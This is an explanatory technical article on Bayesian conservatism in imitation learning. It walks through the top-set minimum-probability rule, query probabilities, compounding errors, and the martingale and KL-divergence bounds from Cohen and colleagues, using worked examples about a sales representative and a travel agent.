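# Bayesian conservatism in sequential decisions: underestimating action probabilities to avoid unfamiliar actions

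## Why is it risky for a learner to guess what its demonstrator would do?

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from what a demonstrator did in various situations and then has to choose actions in the demonstrator's place. As Foster, Block and Misra (2024) explain in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, the method suits tasks where good behaviour is easy to show but hard to write down as a score, such as gripping an object with a robot arm.

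A Bayesian learner keeps several hypotheses about the demonstrator, each with a degree of belief. When it is unsure what the demonstrator would do, it could average these hypotheses and act on the result. Under Bayesian conservatism, it instead sets each action's probability to the lowest value that any plausible hypothesis gives it, and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator to choose. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) worked out this rule and proved several results about it in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. The learner has reason to think these probabilities are too low, but acting on the average can lead it to take actions the demonstrator would not.

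### Histories, policies and weights

A history is everything the learner has observed and done so far. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action after any history. The demonstrator is the person or program whose policy the learner tries to copy, and the imitator is the learner when it acts in the demonstrator's place.

A demonstrator's policy can be random. If she answers the same request one way 70% of the time and another way 30% of the time, a faithful imitator would reproduce those proportions. Her policy can also depend on the whole history, so she may change her habits over the years or treat a client coolly because of a past quarrel.

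The learner begins with a collection of candidate policies, its hypotheses, and gives each one a prior weight, which is the probability it assigns to that hypothesis before seeing anything. The weights sum to one. Each time the demonstrator acts, the learner multiplies every hypothesis's weight by the probability which that hypothesis gave to the chosen action, then rescales so that the weights sum to one again. This is Bayes' rule, and the result is the posterior weight:

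w(π | h) ∝ w(π) × π(a₁ | h₁) × π(a₂ | h₂) × …

Here π is a hypothesis, w(π) its prior weight, and hₖ the history just before action aₖ. The product runs only over the demonstrator's actions, not those the imitator chose for itself.

A learner that guesses what its demonstrator would do may mistake its own guess for evidence of what the demonstrator knows. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize, so a learner who sees the expert open box 1 can infer that the prize is there. If the learner instead picks a box at random, without knowing where the prize is, and treats the pick as though the expert had made it, it will conclude with certainty that the prize is inside. The real chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this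 a self-delusion. A learner can draw conclusions from what happens after it acts, but its own choice of action is not evidence of what the expert knows.

The last definition is the Bayes mixture, the average of all the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by posterior weight:

ξ(a | h) = Σ w(π | h) × π(a | h)

This is the "honest average", the learner's best single estimate of what the demonstrator would do next.

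### Three hypotheses and one doubtful action

Suppose a learner has watched a sales representative answer e-mails from clients. The representative can answer in three ways, A, B and C, and the learner is still considering three hypotheses.

| | Posterior weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
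| Bayes mixture | | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.04 |

The mixture's probability for A is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.61, and the other two are calculated the same way.

The mixture's 4% is the right probability for the learner to use when betting on whether the representative will choose C next. It reflects the learner's uncertainty about which kind of person it has been watching, since no hypothesis in the table describes someone who chooses C 4% of the time. Under two of the hypotheses she never chooses C, and under the third she chooses it constantly.

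An imitator that samples its actions from the mixture can take C because of this doubt. Suppose it never asks for help and the same kind of e-mail keeps arriving. It sees no new demonstrator actions, so the weights don't change and C keeps its 4% probability at every step. The chance of getting through 100 steps without C is 0.96 to the power 100, or about 1.7%, so the imitator takes C at least once with probability of about 98%. By the learner's own beliefs, the chance that the representative would have taken C in those 100 steps is only about 10%, the weight of hypothesis 3, because she would never take it if hypothesis 1 or 2 were true.

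The gap between 10% and 98% comes from repeated sampling. Ortega and colleagues note that sampling from the mixture amounts to drawing a hypothesis at random by weight and then acting on it. An imitator that does this afresh at every step will act on hypothesis 3 in about ten steps out of a hundred, even though it considers that hypothesis unlikely.

If the imitator counted its own actions as evidence, the chance of C over 100 steps in this example would fall to about 10%, because the imitator would gradually settle on one hypothesis. But luck would decide which one. Only hypothesis 3 allows C, so a single C would raise that hypothesis's weight to one. The imitator would then go on choosing C two times in five, certain that it was copying the representative faithfully.

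The error on C is also the most serious of the three, although it is the smallest. If hypothesis 1 is true, the mixture puts A nine percentage points too low and B five points too high, but neither error matters much because the representative takes both actions. Only the error on C can lead the imitator to do something she would never do.

In this example, more observations would help: ten more answers from the representative, seven As and three Bs, would cut the weight of hypothesis 3 from 10% to under 0.1%. But this works only where the demonstrator's past choices bear on the present one. In a new kind of situation, hypotheses that agreed on all the past data, however much there was, can disagree completely. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a Bayesian imitator in a novel setting has to give real credence to many actions the demonstrator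 would never take, because it does not know enough to rule them out. They add that novel settings keep arising, as when developers of self-driving cars encounter road conditions that are missing from their enormous datasets.

### How errors compound

An imitator's actions help to produce the next situation it faces, whereas a weather forecaster's predictions don't affect the next day's weather. One mistake can therefore put the imitator in a situation the demonstrator never encountered, where it has no demonstrations to guide it and is more likely to make another mistake.

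*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how a learner's mistakes can compound. Suppose an episode lasts T steps, and the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator meets. If the learner could stay on the demonstrator's path, it would make Tε mistakes on average. But a mistake can take it off that path, and the expected number can then grow to the order of T²ε.

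*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) sets out the reasoning step by step. If the learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step on the demonstrator's path, its first mistake falls at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case, the learner is then lost for the rest of the episode, so a first mistake at step t loses T − t + 1 steps, where T is the length of the episode. Weighting these losses by their probabilities and summing over t gives an expected loss of at most order T²ε, which can't exceed T. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the expected number of mistakes on the demonstrator's path is 0.1, while the worst-case expected loss on the learner's own path is about 4.9 steps, nearly fifty times as many.

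This argument assumes that the learner does not recover from a mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, confirm that in some problems the cost grows quadratically with the episode length T, but they also give a milder bound, uTε, for a learner with error rate ε in the situations it meets itself. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the episode if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If a good driver could get the car back on the road within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to T. To train a learner that does well in its own situations, they let it act, record what the expert would have done in each situation it reaches, and retrain it on all the data so far. This method beat the earlier ones on a kart-racing game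 and on *Super Mario Bros.*

Foster and colleagues later showed that the quadratic growth in the 2010 result can sometimes be avoided, even by a learner that only studies recordings. The loss grows only linearly if the demonstrator is deterministic and follows the same rule at every step, that rule is among the learner's hypotheses, and the learner fits the recordings by maximising the log-probability of the demonstrated actions. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss divided by episode length did not grow as episodes got longer. For random demonstrators, though, quadratic growth can still be unavoidable.

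If the true policy is not among the hypotheses, the standard method's errors do grow with length, as Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. The experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) support this. Continuous actions, such as the exact angle of a steering wheel, can be worse still. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) gives control problems that look harmless but in which the error of simple learned policies grows exponentially with length. For policies that use only the present state, *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a lower bound that grows as 2 to the power of the episode's length. So errors do not always grow as T²ε, and T²ε is not an upper bound in every setting, but it is a good reason not to assume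 that a low error rate on the demonstrator's path will carry over to the learner's own.

### When there is no second car

All these bounds assume that the episode ends and a new one begins. The 2022 paper by Cohen and colleagues calls such environments "restarting" and notes that all earlier formal work on imitation learning assumed them. A driving program is in a restarting environment if it gets a new car after every crash, but not if it has only one car.

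With restarts, a mistake can spoil at most the rest of one episode. Restarts also give the learner fresh, comparable runs from which it can find out how it goes wrong and what to do about it. Without them, the learner's whole lifetime is one episode and T is the length of that lifetime. A bound that allows the learner to be lost from its first mistake onwards then guarantees almost nothing.

A single wrong guess can do irreversible harm. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly later. They also describe a simpler case, in which a learner must choose between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner has no evidence about which is which, so no method of learning by trial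 can guarantee a good result. Some theories avoid this problem by judging the learner only on how well it does from the state it has reached. That seems to be the wrong standard, because a learner that has taken the bad action then gets a perfect score, since every action left to it is equally poor.

Simulation lets a learner restart after a mistake, but for many jobs the simulator won't be accurate enough. Cohen and colleagues use the example of a sales representative who deals with clients by e-mail. Nobody can restart a relationship with a real client, and no simulation could anticipate everything that clients will want. If answer C in the table loses the client for good, the imitator that samples from the mixture has a 98% chance of sending it within 100 e-mails, and improving its estimates afterwards won't bring the client back.

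A simpler remedy would be to forbid the bad actions outright, but Cohen and Hutter (2020) argue in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that nobody can define the full set of bad outcomes in a complex environment in advance, so a ban would miss the ones nobody thought of. Another is to let the learner take only actions it has already seen the demonstrator take in the same situation. This may work for a weak program in a simple world. In a complex world, the exact same situation rarely recurs, and if the world changes, an action that was safe last year may no longer be safe.

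Being able to ask the demonstrator makes the problem easier, because the learner can find out about an action without trying it. But if the learner asked at every step, the demonstrator would have to make every decision. A learner that knows it is ignorant therefore needs a way to avoid actions the demonstrator might never take, without always asking or being given a list of bad actions.

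## How does the learner underestimate action probabilities?

In their 2022 paper, Cohen and colleagues gave a rule for this that the learner can run at every step:

1. If the demonstrator chose the last action, update the weights by Bayes' rule. If the imitator chose it, leave them alone.
2. Rank the hypotheses by posterior weight, from the heaviest down.
3. Form the top set, which holds the hypotheses the learner takes seriously. A hypothesis gets in if its weight is at least α times the summed weight of itself and all those ranked above it.
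4. Give each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives it.
5. Take each action with that lowest probability, and use whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator to choose.

In symbols, let w₁ be the heaviest posterior weight, w₂ the next heaviest, and so on. The hypothesis in nth place belongs to the top set if

wₙ ≥ α × (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where α (alpha) is a number above 0 and no greater than 1, which the designer picks beforehand. A smaller α lets in more hypotheses and so makes the imitator more cautious. The imitator's own probability for action a after history h is

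m(a | h) = the minimum of π(a | h) over all hypotheses π in the top set

and the query probability, θ (theta), is

θ(h) = 1 − Σ m(a | h)

with the sum running over all the actions.

Under the minimum rule, the imitator takes an action on its own 40% of the time only if every hypothesis in the top set gives that action a probability of at least 40%. If any hypothesis in the set gives the action zero probability, the imitator never takes it on its own, even if that hypothesis has little weight.

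The minima sum to one if all the hypotheses in the top set give the same probabilities, and to less than one if they disagree. Cohen and colleagues (2024) call such an incomplete set of probabilities a semi-distribution, while *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the imitation result, calls it a "semimeasure". With two hypotheses in the top set, θ is half the total absolute difference between their probabilities, so it measures how far they disagree about the present situation.

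The idea of taking the minimum over a set of leading hypotheses comes from the pessimistic agent that Cohen and Hutter described in 2020. That agent plans for the worst case among the world-models that together account for a fixed share of its belief, such as 95%.

### Which hypotheses count

Taking the minimum over all the learner's hypotheses could make it too cautious, because there may be infinitely many of them. Cohen and colleagues allow any collection that can be put in a numbered list, and give the example of all programs that compute a policy within a certain time limit. For almost any action, a collection that rich will contain some program that has matched the demonstrator perfectly so far but now gives the action zero probability. The minimum would then be zero for nearly every action, and the learner would never stop asking for help.

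The threshold α prevents this. The heaviest hypothesis always enters the top set, since the learner compares it only with itself. The weights shrink and the running total grows further down the ranking, so once one hypothesis fails the test, all those below it fail too. The hypothesis in nth place is no heavier than any above it, so the running total is at least n times its weight, and it can pass only if n is at most 1/α. With α = 0.05, the top set never holds more than 20 hypotheses.

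That limit becomes a problem when the learner's belief is spread thinly over many hypotheses. If it starts with a million equally likely hypotheses and α = 0.05, its top set would contain only 20 of them, chosen by its tie-breaking rule, and the truth would almost certainly not be among them. So α has to be small compared with the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The chance that the truth ever drops out of the top set is at most α divided by that weight, so Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below it. But they say they can offer no general guidance on estimating this weight, which the designer has to do without knowing which hypothesis is true.

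### The sales representative again

In the example of the sales representative, the three hypotheses have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Hypothesis 1 has a ratio of 1 to its running total, hypothesis 2 a ratio of 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33, and hypothesis 3 a ratio of 0.1/1, or 0.1. These ratios decide who gets in at each α:

| α | Hypotheses in the top set | A | B | C | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
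| 0.2 | 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

With α = 0.05, hypothesis 3 gives the minimum probabilities for A and B, and the other two hypotheses give the minimum of zero for C. To act on these minima, the imitator can draw a random number between 0 and 1. It sends answer A if the number is below 0.4, sends B if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and asks the representative if it is above 0.6. It never sends C without asking, whereas the imitator that sampled from the Bayes mixture was almost certain to send C within 100 e-mails.

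Suppose hypothesis 3 is true, so the representative chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. With α = 0.05, none of the imitator's own probabilities exceeds hers. With α = 0.2, the imitator has dropped the true hypothesis and sends A and B each ten percentage points too often, even before counting the e-mails it passes on to her.

This error is fairly harmless because the representative does send A and B. It would be worse if hypothesis 3 gave probabilities of 0.6, 0 and 0.4. An imitator with α = 0.2 would still send B 30% of the time, although she would never send it. With α = 0.05, hypothesis 3 would be in the top set, so B's minimum probability would be zero.

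With α = 0.5, the learner can't discover its mistake. Its top set contains only hypothesis 1, so there is no disagreement within the set and θ is zero for every e-mail. Unless the representative steps in without being asked, the learner sees no more of her choices, its weights never change, and it follows hypothesis 1 permanently.

### What one more answer changes

If the learner asks when it has the original weights, and the representative chooses A, the weights become proportional to 0.42, 0.15 and 0.04, because the three hypotheses gave A probabilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. After rescaling they are about 0.69, 0.25 and 0.07. The mixture's probability for C falls from 4% to 2.6%.

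The imitator's own probabilities don't change. With α = 0.05, hypothesis 3 still passes the test with a ratio of 0.066, so the minima are still 0.4, 0.2 and 0. A second A lowers the ratio to 0.042, so hypothesis 3 drops out, the minima become 0.5, 0.3 and 0, and θ falls from 0.4 to 0.2. In this example each hypothesis gives the same probabilities for every e-mail, so the minima change only when a hypothesis enters or leaves the top set.

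If the representative chooses C instead, hypotheses 1 and 2 are ruled out, because both gave C zero probability. Hypothesis 3 then has all the weight, and the imitator adopts its probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 without needing to ask again. This happens for any α, even if hypothesis 3 was outside the top set beforehand, because the imitator keeps updating the weights of hypotheses that drop out of the top set, and they can return.

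But a removed hypothesis can return only if the learner is still asking the representative. With α = 0.2, three As in a row remove both hypothesis 2 and hypothesis 3, and θ goes to zero permanently, so the learner never asks again. If hypothesis 2 is true, the representative's first three answers will all be A with a probability of 12.5%, and the learner will then send A 70% of the time when she would send it 50% of the time. With α = 0.05, it takes at least seven As in a row to remove both hypotheses, which has a probability of about 0.8% if hypothesis 2 is true. Both values of α are far too large by the standard Cohen and colleagues recommend. With α = 0.0001, removing hypothesis 3 would take 14 As in a row rather than two.

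The learner updates its weights as Bayes' rule requires, whereas people in some psychological experiments discount the evidence or update too slowly. Given the same answers, a learner with α = 0.05 and one with α = 0.5 have the same posterior weights and would offer the same odds on the representative's next choice. The learner is cautious only in how it uses the posterior when it has to act. The two learners' beliefs may diverge over time, but only because the more cautious one asks more often and so sees more of her choices.

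### Half a million hypotheses

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the rule with a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. For each recommendation, she decides yes or no on four features: plenty of vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and a look that suits Instagram. Each hypothesis assigns a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 to a "yes" for each client and feature. That makes twelve probabilities with three possible values each, so there are 3 to the power 12, or 531,441, hypotheses.

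They set α to 10⁻¹⁴. If the prior weights are equal, each hypothesis starts with a weight of about two in a million, so all are in the top set. For any feature, there is a hypothesis under which the agent always chooses "yes", so the minimum is zero for every combination that contains a "no". Only four yeses in a row have a positive minimum, (1/3)⁴, or about 1.2%. The first time a client wants a restaurant, the learner therefore asks with a probability of almost 99%. When no client wants one, the agent does nothing under every hypothesis, so the learner does nothing without asking.

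By step 1,000 of the reported run, the learner was nearly certain about the second client. Its leading hypothesis assigned a probability of 22% to the combination of a Michelin star and a photogenic room without vegetarian options or unfamiliar food. The imitator used half that, 11%, because it also took account of hypotheses on which this client gets unfamiliar food two times in three rather than one time in three. The learner's posterior probability for that was only about one in four million, but with α at 10⁻¹⁴ this was still high enough for those hypotheses to affect the imitator's figure.

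### Why not rescale the minima?

Asking takes up the demonstrator's time, and the learner could avoid asking by rescaling the minimum probabilities so that they sum to one. In the example with α = 0.05, dividing 0.4, 0.2 and 0 by their sum of 0.6 gives about 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

The imitator would then send B 33% of the time. Even if hypothesis 1, the learner's favourite, is right, the representative sends B only 30% of the time. If hypothesis 2 is right, the imitator sends A too often, and if hypothesis 3 is right, it sends both A and B too often.

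Distributing the leftover probability differently wouldn't help. The demonstrator's true probabilities sum to one, and so do those of an imitator that never asks. If such an imitator gives one action less than its true probability, it has to give another action more. It can avoid overestimating any action only by matching the true probabilities exactly, and it can't match three different hypotheses at once. An imitator can therefore underestimate every doubtful action only if it assigns some probability to something other than acting.

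Rescaling adds only a small excess to B here and leaves C at zero, but the excess can be much larger when the hypotheses disagree more. Suppose there are two hypotheses about how the representative answers a complaint. Under the first she offers a refund 99% of the time, under the second she offers a replacement 99% of the time, and under both she cancels the client's contract the remaining 1% of the time. The minima are zero for the refund, zero for the replacement and 0.01 for cancelling, so after rescaling the imitator cancels the contract every time. If no action were possible under both hypotheses, every minimum would be zero and there would be nothing to rescale.

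*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) quantifies this for the related problem of drawing one output from several probability distributions, some of which may be unsafe. In the most cautious version of the method, a program picks a distribution at random and draws an output from it. It keeps that output with a probability equal to the lowest probability any of the distributions gives it, divided by the average probability they give it. With the representative's three hypotheses, the program would keep A 75% of the times it drew it and would never keep C. One attempt produces each output with exactly its minimum probability and otherwise produces nothing.

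If the program keeps trying until an output survives, the result is the same as rescaling. After a single attempt, the chance of an unsafe output is no higher than under the safest of the distributions. With unlimited attempts, Kalai and colleagues can guarantee only that the chance is at most 1/Z times that under the safest distribution, where Z is the sum of the minima. They also prove that no other method that always produces an output achieves that factor. For the representative's ordinary e-mails, 1/Z is about 1.7, and for the complaint it is 100.

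Asking doesn't reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly either. If hypothesis 1 is true and α = 0.05, the imitator sends B 20% of the time on its own, and the representative chooses B for 30% of the e-mails the imitator passes to her, which adds 12%. Clients therefore get B 32% of the time, slightly more than the 30% they would get from her alone. But as long as the truth is in the top set, the total probability of any action is at most 1 + θ times its true probability, and so at most double. In the complaint example, the client loses the contract just under 2% of the time, rather than always.

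The learner could instead do nothing with the leftover probability, as the program of Kalai and colleagues does. But for a sales representative, leaving an e-mail unanswered is itself a choice, and perhaps one she would never make. The learner also gains no information by doing nothing, whereas it can update its weights when she answers. It asks her only when the hypotheses in the top set disagree about an e-mail, so her answer can help separate them. If they all agree, θ is zero, and her answer would multiply their weights by the same factor.

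## Why does underestimating keep behaviour close to the demonstrator's?

The minimum rule gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set assigns it. If the true hypothesis is in that set, this probability can't be higher than the demonstrator's. So the imitator is no more likely to take any given action on its own than the demonstrator is to take it.

It also asks her sometimes, and her answers count towards what happens. Write d(a | h) for the probability that the demonstrator takes action a after history h. The imitator takes a unassisted with probability m(a | h). With probability θ(h) it asks her, and she then takes a with her usual probability. The total probability of a is therefore

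m(a | h) + θ(h) × d(a | h) ≤ (1 + θ(h)) × d(a | h)

If she never takes the action, d(a | h) is zero and so is the total, however large θ is.

Suppose hypothesis 1 is true of the sales representative, and α = 0.05, so that θ and the minimum for A are both 0.4. Clients then get A with probability 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.68, B with probability 0.32 and never C. If she acted alone, they would get A with probability 0.7, B with probability 0.3 and never C. The inequality allows probabilities of up to 0.98 for A and 0.42 for B, so the imitator stays much closer to her behaviour here than the inequality requires.

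The factor 1 + θ leaves no such margin if hypothesis 3 is true. The demonstrator would then choose A, B and C with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, while clients get them with probabilities 0.56, 0.28 and 0.16. Clients are exactly 1.4 times as likely to get A or B as they would be from the demonstrator, because the minima for A and B come from hypothesis 3. So no general argument can replace 1 + θ with a smaller factor that depends on θ alone.

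The query probability θ is also the total amount by which the imitator underestimates the demonstrator's action probabilities, because the demonstrator's probabilities sum to 1 and the imitator's minima sum to 1 − θ. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the imitator's unassisted probabilities converge on the demonstrator's as it queries less often. All of this requires the true model of the demonstrator to be in the top set.

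### Why the truth rarely drops out

The true hypothesis can drop out through bad luck, as hypothesis 3 would if it were true and the representative's first two answers were both A. Theorem 2 of the 2022 paper shows that the probability of the true hypothesis dropping out is at most α/w over an unlimited number of steps, where w is its prior weight.

The proof tracks the inverse of the posterior weight on the true model of the demonstrator. This inverse changes only when she acts. If she takes action a after history h, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight by d(a | h)/ξ(a | h), and so the inverse by ξ(a | h)/d(a | h), where d(a | h) is her probability of taking a and ξ is the Bayes mixture. To average the inverse's multiplier, we weight it by d(a | h) and sum over the actions she might take. The d(a | h) cancels, leaving a sum of ξ(a | h), which is at most one because the mixture's probabilities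 sum to one. The inverse therefore can't rise on average.

With hypothesis 3 true, its weight starts at 0.1 and the inverse at 10:

| Her answer | Chance | New weight of hypothesis 3 | New inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.066 | 15.25 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.057 | 17.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

The average is 0.4 × 15.25 + 0.2 × 17.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 10, the same as its starting value. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. If hypothesis 1 is true instead, the inverse weight falls on average, from 1.67 to 1.6, because the mixture puts 4% of its probability on C, which she never chooses. A supermartingale is a quantity that may fall on average but never rises on average. In general the inverse weight is only a supermartingale, which is enough for the proof.

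Shafer, Shen and colleagues (2011), in *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values*, interpret such quantities as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with one dollar, bets at the odds a hypothesis implies, and never risks more than he has. Here the odds come from hypothesis 3, the true one, so a dollar on A pays $2.50 if the demonstrator chooses A. He spreads his dollar as the Bayes mixture would, with 61 cents on A, 35 on B and 4 on C. This leaves him with about $1.53 after an A, $1.75 after a B and 10 cents after a C. The truth's weight is always its starting weight divided by the number of dollars he has, so if he has twenty dollars, the weight is a twentieth of what it was at the start.

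Nobody can expect to make money at fair odds. Jean Ville, who introduced martingales into probability theory in 1939, proved that a gambler betting at fair odds has at most a 1/c chance of ever turning one dollar into c dollars. Textbooks often present this as a form of Doob's inequality. To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as he has c dollars. On average he ends with no more than one dollar. If he reaches c with probability p, those cases contribute at least c × p to the average, and the other cases can't contribute less than zero. So c × p is at most 1.

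The truth's weight starts at w and can fall to α only if the gambler's dollar grows to w/α dollars, which happens with probability at most α/w. While its weight is above α, the truth is in the top set, because the threshold for inclusion is α times a running total that never exceeds one. The truth therefore stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w.

If hypothesis 3 is true and α = 0.05, the chance of dropping it is at most 0.05/0.1, or 50%. The actual chance is 36%, because the learner drops hypothesis 3 if neither of her first two answers is C and otherwise keeps it forever. With α = 0.0001, the chance is at most 0.1%.

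In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a reader suggested that false hypotheses might make the same predictions as the true one until it was dropped from consideration, then all make wrong predictions at once. One of the paper's authors replied that the inverse of the true hypothesis's weight doesn't increase in expectation. While the false hypotheses agree with the true one, Bayes' rule multiplies all their weights by the same factor, so the true hypothesis doesn't lose weight relative to them.

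### From one action to a whole history

A salesperson's employer cares about the whole sequence of e-mails as well as each single one. To compare whole histories, Cohen and colleagues must assume what they call fairness. The environment is fair if what happens next depends on the actions so far but not on who chose them. The demonstrator's policy is fair if her choices don't depend on who chose the earlier actions either.

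The probability of a history is a product of probabilities, one for each action and one for each observation. In a fair setting the observations have the same probabilities whoever is acting, so they cancel in the comparison. Only the actions make a difference, and each contributes a factor of at most 1 + θ. While the truth stays in the top set, a history can therefore be at most

(1 + θ₁) × (1 + θ₂) × … × (1 + θₜ)

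times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator acting throughout. Different patterns of asking can lead to the same actions and observations, so the full proof averages over those patterns.

Fairness is easy to violate in practice. Clients might distrust replies that arrive within a second when others take an hour. The representative might grow careless once the program handles most of her mail. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a commenter pointed out that a user's action and a machine's identical action are physically different events, and that something might exploit the difference. Cohen and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that if the world treats identical actions differently depending on who chose them, it isn't clear what imitation would achieve. That is a good reason to define the aim of imitation this way, but it doesn't show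 that fairness holds in practice. Neither the limit for a single action nor Theorem 2 depends on fairness.

Even in a fair setting, small excesses can multiply. If θ stayed at 0.4 for ten steps, the limit on the ratio would be 1.4 to the power 10, or about 29. So the imitator has to ask less and less for the comparison to remain useful. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of the cubes of all the query probabilities is finite, and at most

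s = |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³

where |A| is the number of available actions.

### How the KL bound follows

To measure the difference between the two courses of events, Cohen and colleagues use the KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x))

with natural logarithms. It is zero if P and Q are the same, and infinite if P allows an outcome that Q rules out. In Theorem 4, P is the distribution of histories when the imitator acts and Q is their distribution when the demonstrator acts. While the truth is in the top set, the bound follows in four steps:

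1. At each step, an action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be from the demonstrator. The logarithm of that ratio is at most log(1 + θ), which is at most θ.
2. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. So for a whole history, the logarithm of the ratio is at most θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₜ.
3. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over the histories the imitator produces, so it can't exceed the expected sum of the query probabilities.
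4. Hölder's inequality limits that sum, given the sum of the cubes S: θ₁ + … + θₜ is at most t^(2/3) × S^(1/3).

The bound grows as t^(2/3) because of the last step in the argument. For a given sum of cubes, the sum of θ is largest when θ is the same at every time step. If the cubes sum to 1 over 1,000 time steps, θ can be 0.1 throughout, and the query probabilities sum to 100. If the cubes sum to 1 over a million time steps, θ can be 0.01 throughout, and the query probabilities sum to 10,000. The limit on total divergence therefore grows by a factor of 100 when the number of time steps grows by a factor of 1,000, and the average divergence per time step goes to zero.

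Cohen and colleagues use Jensen's inequality for the fourth step, which gives the same result here. Their published bound is

s^(1/3) × t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² − log(1 − α/w)

But Theorem 4 as stated has a flaw. It compares the imitator's and demonstrator's distributions after conditioning both on the truth staying in the top set. The proof assumes that if a history keeps the truth in the top set when the imitator acts, it also does so when the demonstrator acts, which isn't always true. Suppose again that hypothesis 3 is true and α = 0.05. If the imitator sends two As by itself, it learns nothing and the truth stays in the set, but if the representative sends the same two As, the imitator updates on both and the truth drops out. The condition therefore excludes this history from the demonstrator's distribution but not from the imitator's, which makes the divergence between them infinite.

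The repair is simple: apply the condition only to the imitator. The four steps then give a slightly smaller bound than the published one,

t^(2/3) × (s / (1 − α/w))^(1/3) − log(1 − α/w)

The extra terms appear because the condition holds with probability at least 1 − α/w, so imposing it can raise the imitator's probabilities, and the expected sum of cubes, by a factor of at most 1/(1 − α/w). These terms have little effect when α is much smaller than w.

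### Why the direction of the divergence matters

KL divergence isn't symmetric. An imitator that samples from the Bayes mixture scores very well in one direction and as badly as possible in the other.

If hypothesis 1 is true, the representative chooses A and B with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, while the mixture gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.61, 0.35 and 0.04. The divergence from the representative to the mixture is only 0.05, because the mixture gives A and B probabilities close to hers. The 4% it gives to C has little effect, since this divergence averages over her choices and she never chooses C. The divergence from the mixture to the representative is infinite, because it averages over the imitator's choices, which can include C.

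Methods that fit a policy by making the demonstrator's recorded actions as probable as possible reduce the first of these numbers. That suits a forecaster, who is penalised for every event she failed to expect. An imitator has more reason to worry about doing things the demonstrator wouldn't, which the divergence from imitator to demonstrator measures. For the conservative imitator with α = 0.05, this divergence is about 0.0009 at this step, while the general limit, θ = 0.4, is more than 400 times as large.

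An upper limit on the imitator's action probabilities does little to stop it from leaving out things the demonstrator would do. In Cohen and colleagues' terms, there may be events that only the demonstrator would cause, but none that only the imitator would. If hypothesis 3 is true, the representative would give answer C to 40% of clients, but the imitator gives it to only 16% while it is still unsure. If C wins the most contracts, the employer will notice the difference.

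### Do unlikely events stay unlikely?

A finite KL divergence rules out events that would be impossible with the demonstrator acting, but it could still let a one-in-a-billion event become fairly common. Cohen and colleagues argue that this would be much worse than an event going from 1% to 2%, because in a world that humans largely run, people keep the most devastating outcomes below even a 1% chance. The rarer an event is, the worse it may be, so a limit on the average loss isn't enough if nobody knows how bad the worst case is.

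Theorem 5 is their answer. Let B be any event within the first t steps, let P_d(B) be its probability if the demonstrator acts throughout, and let P_i(D) be the probability that B happens with the imitator acting and the truth always in the top set. In a fair setting,

P_i(D) ≤ t² × s / L³

where

L = log(t² × s / (27 × P_d(B))) − 3 × log log(1 + t^(2/3) × s^(1/3) / (3 × P_d(B)^(1/3)))

The proof gives a version that is easier to interpret. P_i(D) can't exceed the number x that solves

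x × exp(−(t² × s / x)^(1/3)) = P_d(B)

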